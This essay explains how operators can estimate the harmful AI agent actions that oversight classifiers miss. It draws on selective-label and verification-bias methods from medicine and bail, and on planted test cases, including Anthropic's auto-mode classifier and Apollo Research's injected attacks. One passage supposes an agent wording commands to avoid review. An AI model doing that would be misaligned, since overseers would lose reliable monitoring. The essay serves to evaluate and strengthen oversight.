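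Widening the definition would probably matter more than shortening the deadline, because the deadline starts only at discovery. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January break-in. If the law had covered it, the shorter deadline would have brought the report forward by at most 13 days.

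## Estimating missed cases when only some cases are checked

Incident reports only include harm that somebody noticed. To estimate the rest, an operator can check some of the undeferred cases and generalise from them. Suppose an AI agent takes 100,000 actions in a month. The system defers 5,000 of them, and reviewers find that 200 of those are harmful. Nobody looks at the other 95,000. The system's sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.2% (200/95,200), if all the unreviewed actions are harmful, to 100% (200/200), if none are. Reviewing the deferred actions more carefully would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about the other 95,000.

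### Labels that depend on an earlier decision

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail to illustrate the general difficulty. A judge releases some defendants before trial and detains others. Researchers can observe failures to return to court only among the released defendants, who are not a random sample. Judges release people they consider safe, partly because of things that no dataset records, such as how the defendant behaved in court. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) identifies the same problem wherever AI might improve on human decisions, since the data for judging a new system come from decisions made under the old one.

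Selective labels also affect what a model learns. Let Y be the outcome, X the recorded facts about a case, and D = 1 a decision that allows someone to see the outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that a model trained on the visible outcomes estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), although its users want P(Y | X). In the agent example, a model trained on the reviewers' findings would estimate an action's risk given that the system had already rated it risky enough to defer.

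Bail decisions are in one way harder to check than deferral decisions, because a detained defendant never has the chance to miss a court date and there is no outcome to find. When an action is taken without deferral, someone can still examine it afterward if it left traces.

Medical researchers call a version of this problem verification bias. Doctors mostly give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, to patients whose screening test was abnormal, so they learn little about whether the other patients have the disease. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer, where doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a certain level. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification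 bias in 54% of them.

Counting every unchecked case as harmless hides any missed cases among them. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, note that some definitions of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, depend on laboratory tests, so a patient without a test result is negative by definition. If doctors test one group of patients less often, the illness will look rarer in that group than it is. In the agent example, this method would give a sensitivity of 100% however many of the other 95,000 actions were harmful.

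More sophisticated ways of filling in missing labels also involve assumptions. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares five methods on bail data and finds that the choice of method substantially changes the resulting model's predictions.

### Scaling up from a random audit

Suppose the operator picks 1,900 of the undeferred actions at random, and reviewers find one harmful action among them. If we count only the checked actions, the system deferred 200 of 201 harmful ones, a sensitivity of 99.5%. This estimate is far too high, because reviewers checked every deferred action but only one in 50 of the others.

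A correction by Begg and Greenes, widely used in medicine, scales each group up to its full size. Let n be the number of actions in a group, v the number that reviewers checked and h the number of those that were harmful. With D for deferred and U for undeferred actions,

**sensitivity = (n_D × h_D / v_D) / (n_D × h_D / v_D + n_U × h_U / v_U).**

The deferred group contributes 5,000 × 200 / 5,000 = 200 harmful actions. The undeferred group contributes 95,000 × 1 / 1,900 = 50. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 200/250, or 80%, and the missed-case rate is about 0.5 per 1,000.

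The correction also makes a large difference in medical studies. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of needle biopsies for breast cancer, the correction lowered the estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%.

The formula allows the screening result to affect who gets the definitive test, but assumes that having the disease does not directly affect it (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022, *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*). In an audit, harmful and harmless undeferred actions must therefore be equally likely to be checked. Reviewers can ensure this by choosing actions at random, but not by checking the ones users complained about. If they checked 1,900 of those and found 20 of the 50 harmful undeferred actions, the formula would put the number missed at 1,000 and the sensitivity at 17%.

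The method also requires checks on at least some undeferred cases. Day and colleagues analysed a prostate-screening study in which 403 men each had three screening tests, and doctors advised a biopsy if any test was positive. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, because separate software had flagged his scan. The correction therefore applied his result to the other 220, although he was not chosen at random. It barely changed the sensitivity estimates, presumably because his biopsy was clear. Day and colleagues repeat earlier advice that studies should give the definitive test to a random sample of people who screen negative.

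### How much one finding can show

The estimate of 50 missed actions depends on a single finding. The estimated sensitivity would have been 67% with two findings and 100% with none. An exact 95% interval for one finding in 1,900 runs from about 1 missed action to about 280, so the sensitivity could be between 42% and 99%. This is much narrower than the original range of 0.2% to 100%, but still too wide to show whether an operator has kept a promise to catch 90% of harmful actions.

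The audit results also don't show whether the operator should defer more. In an earlier example, review broke even at one harmful case per 2,000 reviews. The audit's estimate is close to that, at one in 1,900, but the interval runs from one in 340 to one in 75,000.

Additional audits narrow the interval slowly. If reviewers audited 19,000 actions and found ten harmful ones, the interval would shrink to roughly 70% to 90%, but they would have done nearly four times as many audits as ordinary reviews.

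Cronin and Vickers show how much precision screening studies lose this way. They simulated a study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease, and gave the definitive test to 10% of participants, mostly those with high screening scores. They then estimated the chance that the screening test would score a sick person above a healthy one. The true value was 0.75, but the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of 100 people who all got the definitive test would have been about as precise.

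The correction is most misleading when the audit finds no missed cases. Cronin and Vickers discuss a cervical-cancer study in which 122 of 435 participants had the definitive examination. None of the examined participants with a negative screening test had the disease, and the study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case among them would have reduced it to 70%.

If n random audits of undeferred actions find no harm, the rule of three says, with 95% confidence, that at most about 3/n of those actions are harmful. If a share p is harmful, the chance of finding none in n audits is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the 1,900 audits had found no harm, up to 150 of the 95,000 undeferred actions could still have been harmful, and the sensitivity could have been as low as 57%.

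To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, the operator needs 30,000 audits without a finding, six times the number of deferred actions. Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models left about 472 million transcripts without a second-stage review. If a random sample of 30,000 of these contained no serious incidents, the full set could still contain about 47,000. Ruling out a rate of one in 10 million would take 30 million audits, which only software could carry out.

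### Harm that reviewers do not recognise

So far, the example assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action they see. Suppose they recognise only half, among both the deferred and the audited actions. The 200 harmful actions they found among the deferred ones then represent 400, and the one they found in the audit represents 100 missed actions instead of 50. The estimated sensitivity is still correct, because 400/500 is also 80%. But the reviewers let through 200 of the harmful actions that the system deferred, so with the 100 that the system missed, 300 of the 500 harmful actions went ahead.

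*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) reports a similar result from a simulation. When the chance of seeing a label depended only on the label itself, measured sensitivity stayed at its true value of 75%. It rose to 85% when easy cases were more likely to have labels, and fell to 63% when hard cases were more likely to have them.

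The errors also stop cancelling out if reviewers recognise harm better in one group than in the other. For example, reviewers may look less carefully at an audited action because the system let it through. The audit would then underestimate the harm among undeferred actions, and the estimated sensitivity would be too high.

### Auditing riskier cases more often

An operator can give some undeferred actions a higher chance of an audit than others. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed harmful actions are among the 5,000 actions with scores just below the threshold, and the other 10 are among the remaining 90,000. The operator audits 1,000 actions from the first group and 900 from the second, for the same total of 1,900. On average, reviewers will find eight harmful actions in the first group and 0.1 in the second.

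Treating this as a simple random sample would give 8/1,900 × 95,000, or about 400 missed actions, which is eight times too many. The operator must instead weight each harmful action found by the inverse of its chance of being audited. Each one found in the risky group counts as five, because the chance there was one in five, and each one found in the other group counts as 100, because the chance there was one in 100. Usually all eight findings come from the risky group, and the estimate is 8 × 5 = 40. Occasionally, reviewers will also find one of the ten harmful actions in the other group, and the estimate will jump to about 140. Over many repetitions, the estimates average 50, which is the true number.

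Weighting makes the estimate more reliable here, with a standard deviation of about 34 missed actions, compared with 50 for a uniform audit of the same size. But if the operator put 1,850 audits into the risky group and only 50 into the other 90,000 actions, the standard deviation would rise to about 134, because each missed action found among the 90,000 would count as 1,800. Concentrating on risky cases is a good way to stop harm, but overdoing it makes the estimate of the total less reliable.

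Corbin and colleagues applied the same weighting to software that alerts doctors when a laboratory test is unnecessary because its result is predictable. If doctors follow the advice, nobody runs the test, so the software's easiest cases have no results to check its predictions against. In simulations with three models, measuring performance only on the remaining cases underestimated it by up to 20%, which could lead a hospital to abandon a tool that worked. They propose withholding a random share of the alerts. If the share is 5%, each case with a withheld alert counts as 20 cases. In their simulations, this recovered the true performance.

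This method works because the hospital uses a random-number generator to choose which alerts to withhold, so it knows the exact probability of withholding each one. The hospital could instead estimate how often doctors ignore an alert, but that probably depends on patient details that are not in the records.

### Is checking at random acceptable?

Weighting fails if some kinds of cases have no chance of being checked. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, analyse this condition for software that can decline to answer. They estimate how well the software would have done if forced to answer every time, treating the answers it withheld as missing data. If the software always declines a certain type of case, it could be arbitrarily bad at those cases and no one could tell. They therefore suggest that auditors could require vendors to build in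 a minimum chance of an answer for every case.

In one experiment by Choe and colleagues, two image classifiers shared the same underlying model but used different fixed thresholds for declining to answer, which violated the condition. The method still gave the correct result, that the classifiers were equally good. Choe and colleagues explain that this worked because the two declined similar images and would have scored similarly on them, but an operator cannot count on that similarity.

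Palomba and colleagues object that such randomness is "impractical/unethical" in a deferral system, where nobody sends cases to a human at random. The objection is strong if randomness means withholding human review from a case that needs it, as when a clinic lets software alone decide one in 20 suspicious mammograms. But the audit in the example only adds reviews, and every action above the threshold still goes to a human. The 1,900 audits add 38% to the work of reviewing 5,000 deferred actions.

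Sometimes the check itself is harmful. Giving biopsies to randomly chosen men with normal results would hurt some of them. A second reading of a mammogram by a radiologist is much less of a burden, though it can lead to unnecessary recalls. In the AITIC trial in Spain, radiologists read all the examinations that the software would have cleared, so the trial in effect audited every undeferred case. Reading an AI agent's log after the event is usually harmless, although logs can contain private data. The ethical objection therefore seems weak for most agent audits, but the practical objection remains for very rare harms.

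### Using reviewers who differ in leniency

Without random checks, an estimate has to rely on other assumptions about the unchecked cases. *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about using past decisions to learn which cases to defer. Its method assumes a limit on how strongly unrecorded factors influenced those decisions.

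Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between decision-makers in a method called contraction. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900 and the strict one releases 700. To test whether software could do better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people, researchers start with the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes they know, and remove the 200 the software rates as riskiest. If 50 of the remaining 700 failed to appear in court, compared with 70 of the 700 the strict judge released, the software did better.

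The comparison is fair only if defendants were assigned to judges at random, since otherwise the lenient judge might have had safer defendants. It also depends heavily on one judge's cases and provides no information about the 100 defendants whom even that judge detained.

A similar comparison could work for deferral. Suppose a second team runs the same agent on another 100,000 randomly assigned actions but defers 10,000 of them. The additional 5,000 have scores just below the first team's threshold, and reviewers find 40 harmful actions among them. The first team has then probably missed about 40, so its sensitivity is at most about 83%. The comparison can show that a threshold is too high, but it can't show that one is low enough, because neither team has reviewed its 90,000 lowest-scoring actions. The lower limit on the first team's sensitivity is therefore still 0.2%.

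Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call contraction a heuristic and ask when differences between decision-makers can reveal the true risk. They treat the assignment as an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a label exists but is unrelated to the label itself. This requires that:

- the decision-makers follow different rules;
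- assignment is as good as random, at least among cases with the same recorded features;
- who decides affects the recorded label only by determining whether anyone sees it.

These conditions are not enough for an exact answer. Chen and colleagues prove that their formula is correct only if one further condition holds. Roughly, among cases that look the same in the data, the effect of the decision-maker on whether a label exists must be unrelated to the risk. For two teams and no recorded features, the formula becomes

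**share harmful = (difference in share found harmful) / (difference in share deferred).**

In the example, this gives (0.0024 − 0.0020) / (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.008, or 800 harmful actions per 100,000. If 10 more are hidden among the 90,000, the correct number is 250. The formula overestimates because it treats the 5,000 additional actions as typical, but the second team deferred them because they looked risky. Chen and colleagues consider the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong and derive upper and lower limits for cases where those assumptions fail. In a deferral system, a risk score determines which cases are checked, so this approach can probably give only limits.

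### Treating agreement among experts as a label

When experts almost always consider a certain type of case harmless, De-Arteaga and colleagues use that judgement as the label for such cases. They first train a model to predict the human decisions from the recorded facts. They then label cases with less than a 5% predicted chance of being investigated as harmless and add them to the training data, alongside the cases with real outcomes.

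They tested this on data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decided which referrals to investigate. Only investigated referrals had an outcome label, which recorded whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within two years. The added labels made little difference to overall performance, probably because the model predicted rejection with high confidence for only a few referrals.

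The benefit was much clearer in partly artificial data. A model trained only on investigated referrals did poorly, but this showed only when the test data included cases that workers had confidently rejected. De-Arteaga and colleagues had constructed these data so that the rejected cases were harmless. The experiment therefore tests how much the method helps when experts are right, and gives no evidence about whether they are right in practice.

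The experts could also share a blind spot. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports that, in later simulations, a version of the approach performed best in every case except its "failure mode". The paper also simulates experts with a shared bias.

This assumption looks risky for AI agents. Developers may all approve a familiar command because it is usually safe, even on the rare occasion when it is not. The operator would also need records from a time when people had to approve every action, because nobody makes a decision on an undeferred action, whereas hotline workers made one on every call.

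Even if the assumption were true, the method might not narrow the range much. Suppose experts would agree that 80,000 of the 95,000 undeferred actions are harmless. The remaining 15,000 could still all be harmful, so the lower limit for sensitivity would rise only from 0.2% to 1.3%.

### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

Palomba and colleagues use the threshold itself. Cases just above it go to a human and cases just below it do not, but they should otherwise be very similar. If the human is right in 95% of cases just above the threshold and the software is right in 92% just below it, deferring cases at that point raises accuracy by about three percentage points. Economists and medical researchers call this a regression discontinuity design. In symbols, it estimates

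**E[T(1) − T(0) | K = κ],**

where K is the score, κ is the threshold, T(1) is 1 if the human would be right and 0 otherwise, and T(0) is the same for the software.

If accuracy is all that matters, a positive result suggests deferring more and a negative one suggests deferring less. Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral systems on one artificial and four real datasets, including hate speech and chest X-rays. On the artificial data, the method gave sensible results. When the software decided only 20% of cases, humans were 36 percentage points less accurate than the software on cases at the threshold, so the system was deferring too much. When the software decided 60%, humans were 49 points more accurate. The whole system was most accurate when the software decided between 40% and 50% of cases, where the method found no significant difference between humans and software at the threshold.

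Many of the effects on the real datasets were not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues suggest that the test sets may have been too small, or that humans and software may have been about equally accurate near the threshold. Effects would be even harder to detect if harms were rare, because few cases near any threshold would be harmful.

The design also assumes that the accuracy of both humans and software changes smoothly around the threshold. Nobody can test this directly, because human decisions are missing on one side and software decisions on the other. The assumption could fail if, for example, people try harder when they know that the software has deferred a case. Researchers can look for warning signs, such as an unusually large number of cases just below the threshold. In a system for AI agents, such a cluster could mean that an agent was wording its commands to avoid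 review.

A more basic limitation for oversight is that the method estimates the missing human decisions but does not supply the correct answers. Palomba and colleagues had the correct answer for every test case, so they could count the software's errors just below the threshold. The operator in the agent example has no labels for actions just below the threshold, and therefore nothing to compare with the reviewers' findings just above it. A random audit of those 5,000 actions would supply labels, but the result would not apply to the 90,000 actions further down.

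## Planted cases and expert judgement in place of outcomes

Random audits are inefficient when harm is rare, because reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless cases. An operator can avoid this by planting cases it already knows are bad. It can also ask people or AI models to judge real cases, then use their verdicts as outcome labels. Anthropic has done both to evaluate auto mode in its coding agent, Claude Code.

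In auto mode, fixed rules allow certain actions outright, such as reading files or editing those in the user's project. A classifier, itself an AI model, checks riskier actions before they run. Its fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever it flags. An action that both stages flag does not run, and the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, control returns to the user.

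A block is only a step towards deferral, and a human may never look at the blocked action. In March 2026, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session would reach 20 false blocks only after about 5,000 checks of harmless actions. Users therefore provide few labels even for the actions the classifier blocks.

### Real actions and invented ones

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors in March on three sets of actions:

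| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real) | Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine of the 52 real actions, which gives an exact 95% interval from 8% to 30%. The 52 include only actions that somebody noticed. A larger collection of the same kind would narrow the interval but still omit unnoticed actions. If those are also harder for the classifier to recognise, the true rate is higher than 17%.

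The 5.7% miss rate is more precise, with an interval of roughly 4% to 7%, but it comes from data-leak attempts that Anthropic generated for the test. The classifier missed real dangerous actions three times as often. This is a good reason not to use 5.7% as an estimate for real work, though it does not prove that synthetic cases are always easier, because the two sets contain different kinds of danger.

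The table also shows a choice of threshold. Adding the second stage avoids about 810 false blocks per 10,000 harmless actions, but lets through another 10% or so of the dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the operator avoids about 780 false blocks for each additional dangerous action it lets through. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, it avoids about 7,800. Since a false block usually leads only to a retry, the second stage might be worth adding only at the lower rate. The test sets cannot show which rate the operator faces, because Anthropic decided how many dangerous actions to put in them.

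### One dangerous prompt for each tester

For a larger experiment, which Anthropic reported in August, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The classifier then judged the same commands, and the published totals give this table:

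| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 commands (13.6%) and the classifier caught 937 (89%). The labels are unusually good because the experimenters chose the commands and knew each was dangerous. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. The experiment therefore strongly supports the claim that people clicking through prompts miss most of the obvious dangers that a classifier would stop.

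The comparison is weaker evidence about people who are protecting their own work, because the testers used an environment built for the study and had nothing in it to lose. The gap might also be smaller or larger for subtler dangers. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it planted. If there were only 20, the classifier's 110 misses could mostly be repeated failures on two or three of them, and the 89% would be much less certain than a sample of 1,053 suggests. The comparison also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands.

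The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If preventing one bad case is worth 2,000 reviews, as in the invented example used earlier, asking a user early in a session is worthwhile when the risk is above one in 340. After 50 prompts, the risk has to be above one in 100. A fixed threshold will therefore be wrong for part of a long session.

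### What a user's approval is worth as a label

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An operator might be tempted to treat each approval as an expert's verdict that the action was safe. But suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and users catch 13.6% of those, as the testers did. The share of approved actions that are dangerous is then

0.001 × 0.864 / 0.97 ≈ 0.00089.

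The risk was 1 in 1,000 before the user answered and is about 0.9 in 1,000 after an approval, so an approval gives the operator almost no information. A refusal is more informative because it raises the risk to about 4.5 in 1,000, but more than 99% of refused actions would still be harmless. Users presumably refuse most of them for reasons other than harm, such as disliking the agent's approach.

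Users do sometimes exercise judgement, despite the low refusal rate. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read a plan more carefully than a single command. Many commands also run without the user making a decision at the time. About half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that allows some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. A log in which nearly every command went ahead may therefore contain few human judgements.

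### Planted threats at airports

Airports have much more experience with planted cases. Many use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the security officer presses a button to report something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years.

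Buser and colleagues compared officers' scores on planted images with their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers found the item in 79% of these tests. An officer whose score on planted images was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of finding it, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The planted images are therefore useful for comparing officers. But officers detected a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, and Buser and colleagues warn that someone who finds 90% of planted images should not be expected to find 90% of actual threats. An airport could use such scores to decide who needs training, but not to verify a claim about how many weapons get through.

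Planted cases also become less informative over time. The average score rose over the four years, perhaps because officers improved or because they had started to recognise the images. Each of the two image libraries held about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them every year. As more officers approached a perfect score, it became harder to tell them apart. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between officers. Reaching it took 93 planted images per officer at first and 189 by the end.

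An independent test of how well Claude Code resists instructions hidden in the material it reads had a similar problem. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with no permission checks. The models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so the result shows little about how much protection it adds.

One remedy is to keep some cases secret. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that had worked. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic could improve the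 classifier without outcome labels, at least against attacks of this kind. It cautions that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted.

### Test mammograms

British breast screening relies on an open test instead of hidden cases. Every reader must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, which provides sets of 60 mammograms twice a year, including many difficult cancers (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*).

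A comparison of 452 English readers tested whether PERFORMS scores reflect performance in actual screening. Readers whose poor scores made them outliers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, while the others found 7.9. Across all readers, the correlation between cancer detection in the test and in practice was only 0.18, partly because chance strongly affects detection rates in practice. A reader with 4,500 readings over three years, the minimum for the comparison, would find about 35 cancers. At that volume, chance alone would give detection rates a standard deviation of about 1.3 per 1,000. The observed figure for all readers was 1.55, so even a perfect test of skill could not have predicted such results well.

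Researchers have also given the test to software. RSNA's *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* reports that a commercial system had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 77% on 120 PERFORMS cases, compared with averages of 90% and 76% for 552 human readers. Because the test included only 70 cancerous breasts, the software's true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 82% to 97%.

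A programme should not expect the same sensitivity in practice, because a test set can contain only cancers that somebody eventually found. The 52 dangerous actions have the same limitation. Medicine can partly overcome it by waiting for missed cancers to be found. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) included some mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal one or two years before a later screen found the cancer, and that showed the tumour in retrospect. AI developers could similarly build planted cases from incidents they discovered late, such as the January break-in that Anthropic found in August, although these cases would still omit harm that nobody ever discovers.

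### How rarity affects human reviewers

*Assessing reader performance in radiology, an imperfect science* gives four reasons why test sets may not reflect practice: readers know that someone is watching, the setting is artificial, the permitted answers are too simple, and abnormalities are much more common than in real work. Evans and colleagues studied the effect of how common cancers are at an American hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, under invented names. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, in a single session.

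The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. All six readers in the session found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed, so those tumours were clearly visible. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but they argue that radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real.

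Psychologists separate two possible explanations for such a change. Reviewers may become worse at telling bad cases from harmless ones, or they may demand more evidence before calling a case bad. The usual measures are

**d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)**

**c = −½ [z(sensitivity) + z(false-alarm rate)],**

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means more reluctance to raise an alarm. The radiologists' false-alarm rate was 20% in normal work and 27% in the session. Moving from the session to normal work therefore raised c from −0.28 to 0.16 and lowered d′ from 1.8 to 1.4, though with only 50 cancers the fall in d′ could be chance.

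Larger collections of data suggest that reluctance is the main cause. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity caused a large shift in c but no reliable change in d′. The shift may be somewhat exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Few of the experiments made targets rarer than 1%, and harmful agent actions are probably much rarer than that.

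An operator who measures reviewers on a test set full of bad cases will therefore overestimate s, the chance that they catch a bad case in real work. Hidden cases give a better estimate if there are few of them. But planting cases also changes how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 real trials. Adding 50 planted trials that all contained a T raised the overall share to 25%, and the students then found more of the Ts in the real trials.

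That is a welcome side effect, but it depends on how closely the planted cases resemble the real ones. When the students searched for two different letters, they benefited more on the letter that appeared more often in the planted trials. A company that regularly plants file deletions among its approval prompts may therefore make reviewers better at spotting deletions but no better at noticing a leaked password. Its measured s would then be too high for leaks.

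### From a detection rate to a number of missed cases

Planted cases do not show how common real harm is, but an operator can combine them with the harm it has already caught. If the system caught F harmful actions and its sensitivity is S, the number it missed is about

**F × (1 − S) / S.**

Suppose it caught 200 in a month. At the 89% catch rate from the experiment with testers, it would have missed about 25. At the 83% rate from the 52 real actions, it would have missed 41, with a range of 17 to 86 because of the uncertainty in that rate. The operator can make this estimate without auditing any undeferred actions.

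The formula is correct only if real harm is as easy to catch as planted harm. Suppose the system catches 89% of familiar harms but none of another kind, which makes up a fifth of all harms. If it caught 200 harmful actions, it missed about 81, but the formula would give 25. Planting thousands more familiar cases would narrow the margin of error around 25 without correcting it. A random audit could reveal the other kind, because a harm can appear in the sample without anyone having imagined it in advance, although reviewers would still have to recognise it.

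### Real sessions graded by a model

Judging real cases avoids the need to invent them. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, rated a 7 for severity. Harmful actions rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

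This is the only comparison that uses harm in real sessions, but its denominator is flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions. The same percentages would then mean 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode, which reverses the result. Harm in unflagged sessions would not count. Users also chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have preferred to approve commands themselves.

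The grader's errors could matter too, especially if it is similar to the classifier. In a hypothetical example, agents attempt 100 harmful actions in each mode, and the classifier and the grader detect the same 80. In auto mode, the classifier stops those 80 and the grader misses the 20 that go ahead. With manual approval, users stop about 14, and the grader detects about 69 of the 86 that go ahead. Auto mode is safer in this example, because 20 harmful actions go ahead rather than 86, but the grader makes it look perfect. The actual 2.4% shows that the grader detected some harm in auto mode, so its errors cannot overlap completely with the classifier's. A partial overlap could still make the gap between the modes look wider than it is.

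### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Statisticians can estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests without knowing any of the right answers. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) does this by applying both tests to people from two populations with different rates of the disease. For AI agents, the tests could be a classifier and an AI grader, and the populations could be the actions of two teams, one doing riskier work than the other.

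Let p be the share of harmful actions in a team, s₁ and s₂ the sensitivities of the two tests, and f₁ and f₂ their false-alarm rates. If the tests make their errors independently, the share of actions that both flag is

**p × s₁ × s₂ + (1 − p) × f₁ × f₂.**

Similar formulas give the share that only the classifier flags, the share that only the grader flags and the share that neither flags. These four shares add up to one, so each team provides three independent numbers, which are too few to solve for five unknowns. A second team adds three numbers but only one unknown, its own p, provided that the tests' error rates are the same for both teams. The equations can then be solved, because there are six numbers for six unknowns.

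The equations have two solutions, because swapping the meanings of "harmful" and "harmless" produces the same counts. Assuming that the tests do better than chance rules out one of them.

Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a sanatorium in Missouri. The method estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that one test missed 3.4% of cases and the other 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% respectively, close to the estimates, but this check required patients already known to have the disease.

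### Errors that judges share

Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two AI models that read the same log are much less likely to meet that condition. The next example shows what can happen. Each team's agents take 10,000 actions, and for simplicity there are no false alarms:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the action | 81 | 405 |
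| Only the classifier flags it | 9 | 45 |
| Only the grader flags it | 9 | 45 |
| Neither flags it | 9,901 | 9,505 |

The method would conclude that each model catches 90% of harmful actions, and that 1% of team A's actions and 5% of team B's are harmful. These numbers reproduce the table exactly, but the table would be the same if harm were twice as common and half of it looked harmless to both models. Each model would then catch only 45% of the harm. Team A would have 101 unflagged harmful actions instead of one, and team B would have 505 instead of five. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because the expected counts are the same under both.

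*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) examines the related case of three tests and one population, and concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. Researchers also can't count on noticing the failure. The two-team method estimates six unknowns from six numbers, which leaves no data to test the assumptions. Adding more tests makes checks possible, but according to *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, the usual checks are too weak at the sample sizes typical of medical studies.

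Adding a human to two similar AI judges could make the human appear less accurate than they are. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* shows through simulation that when two observers make the same mistakes, the estimates overstate their accuracy and understate that of a third observer who works independently.

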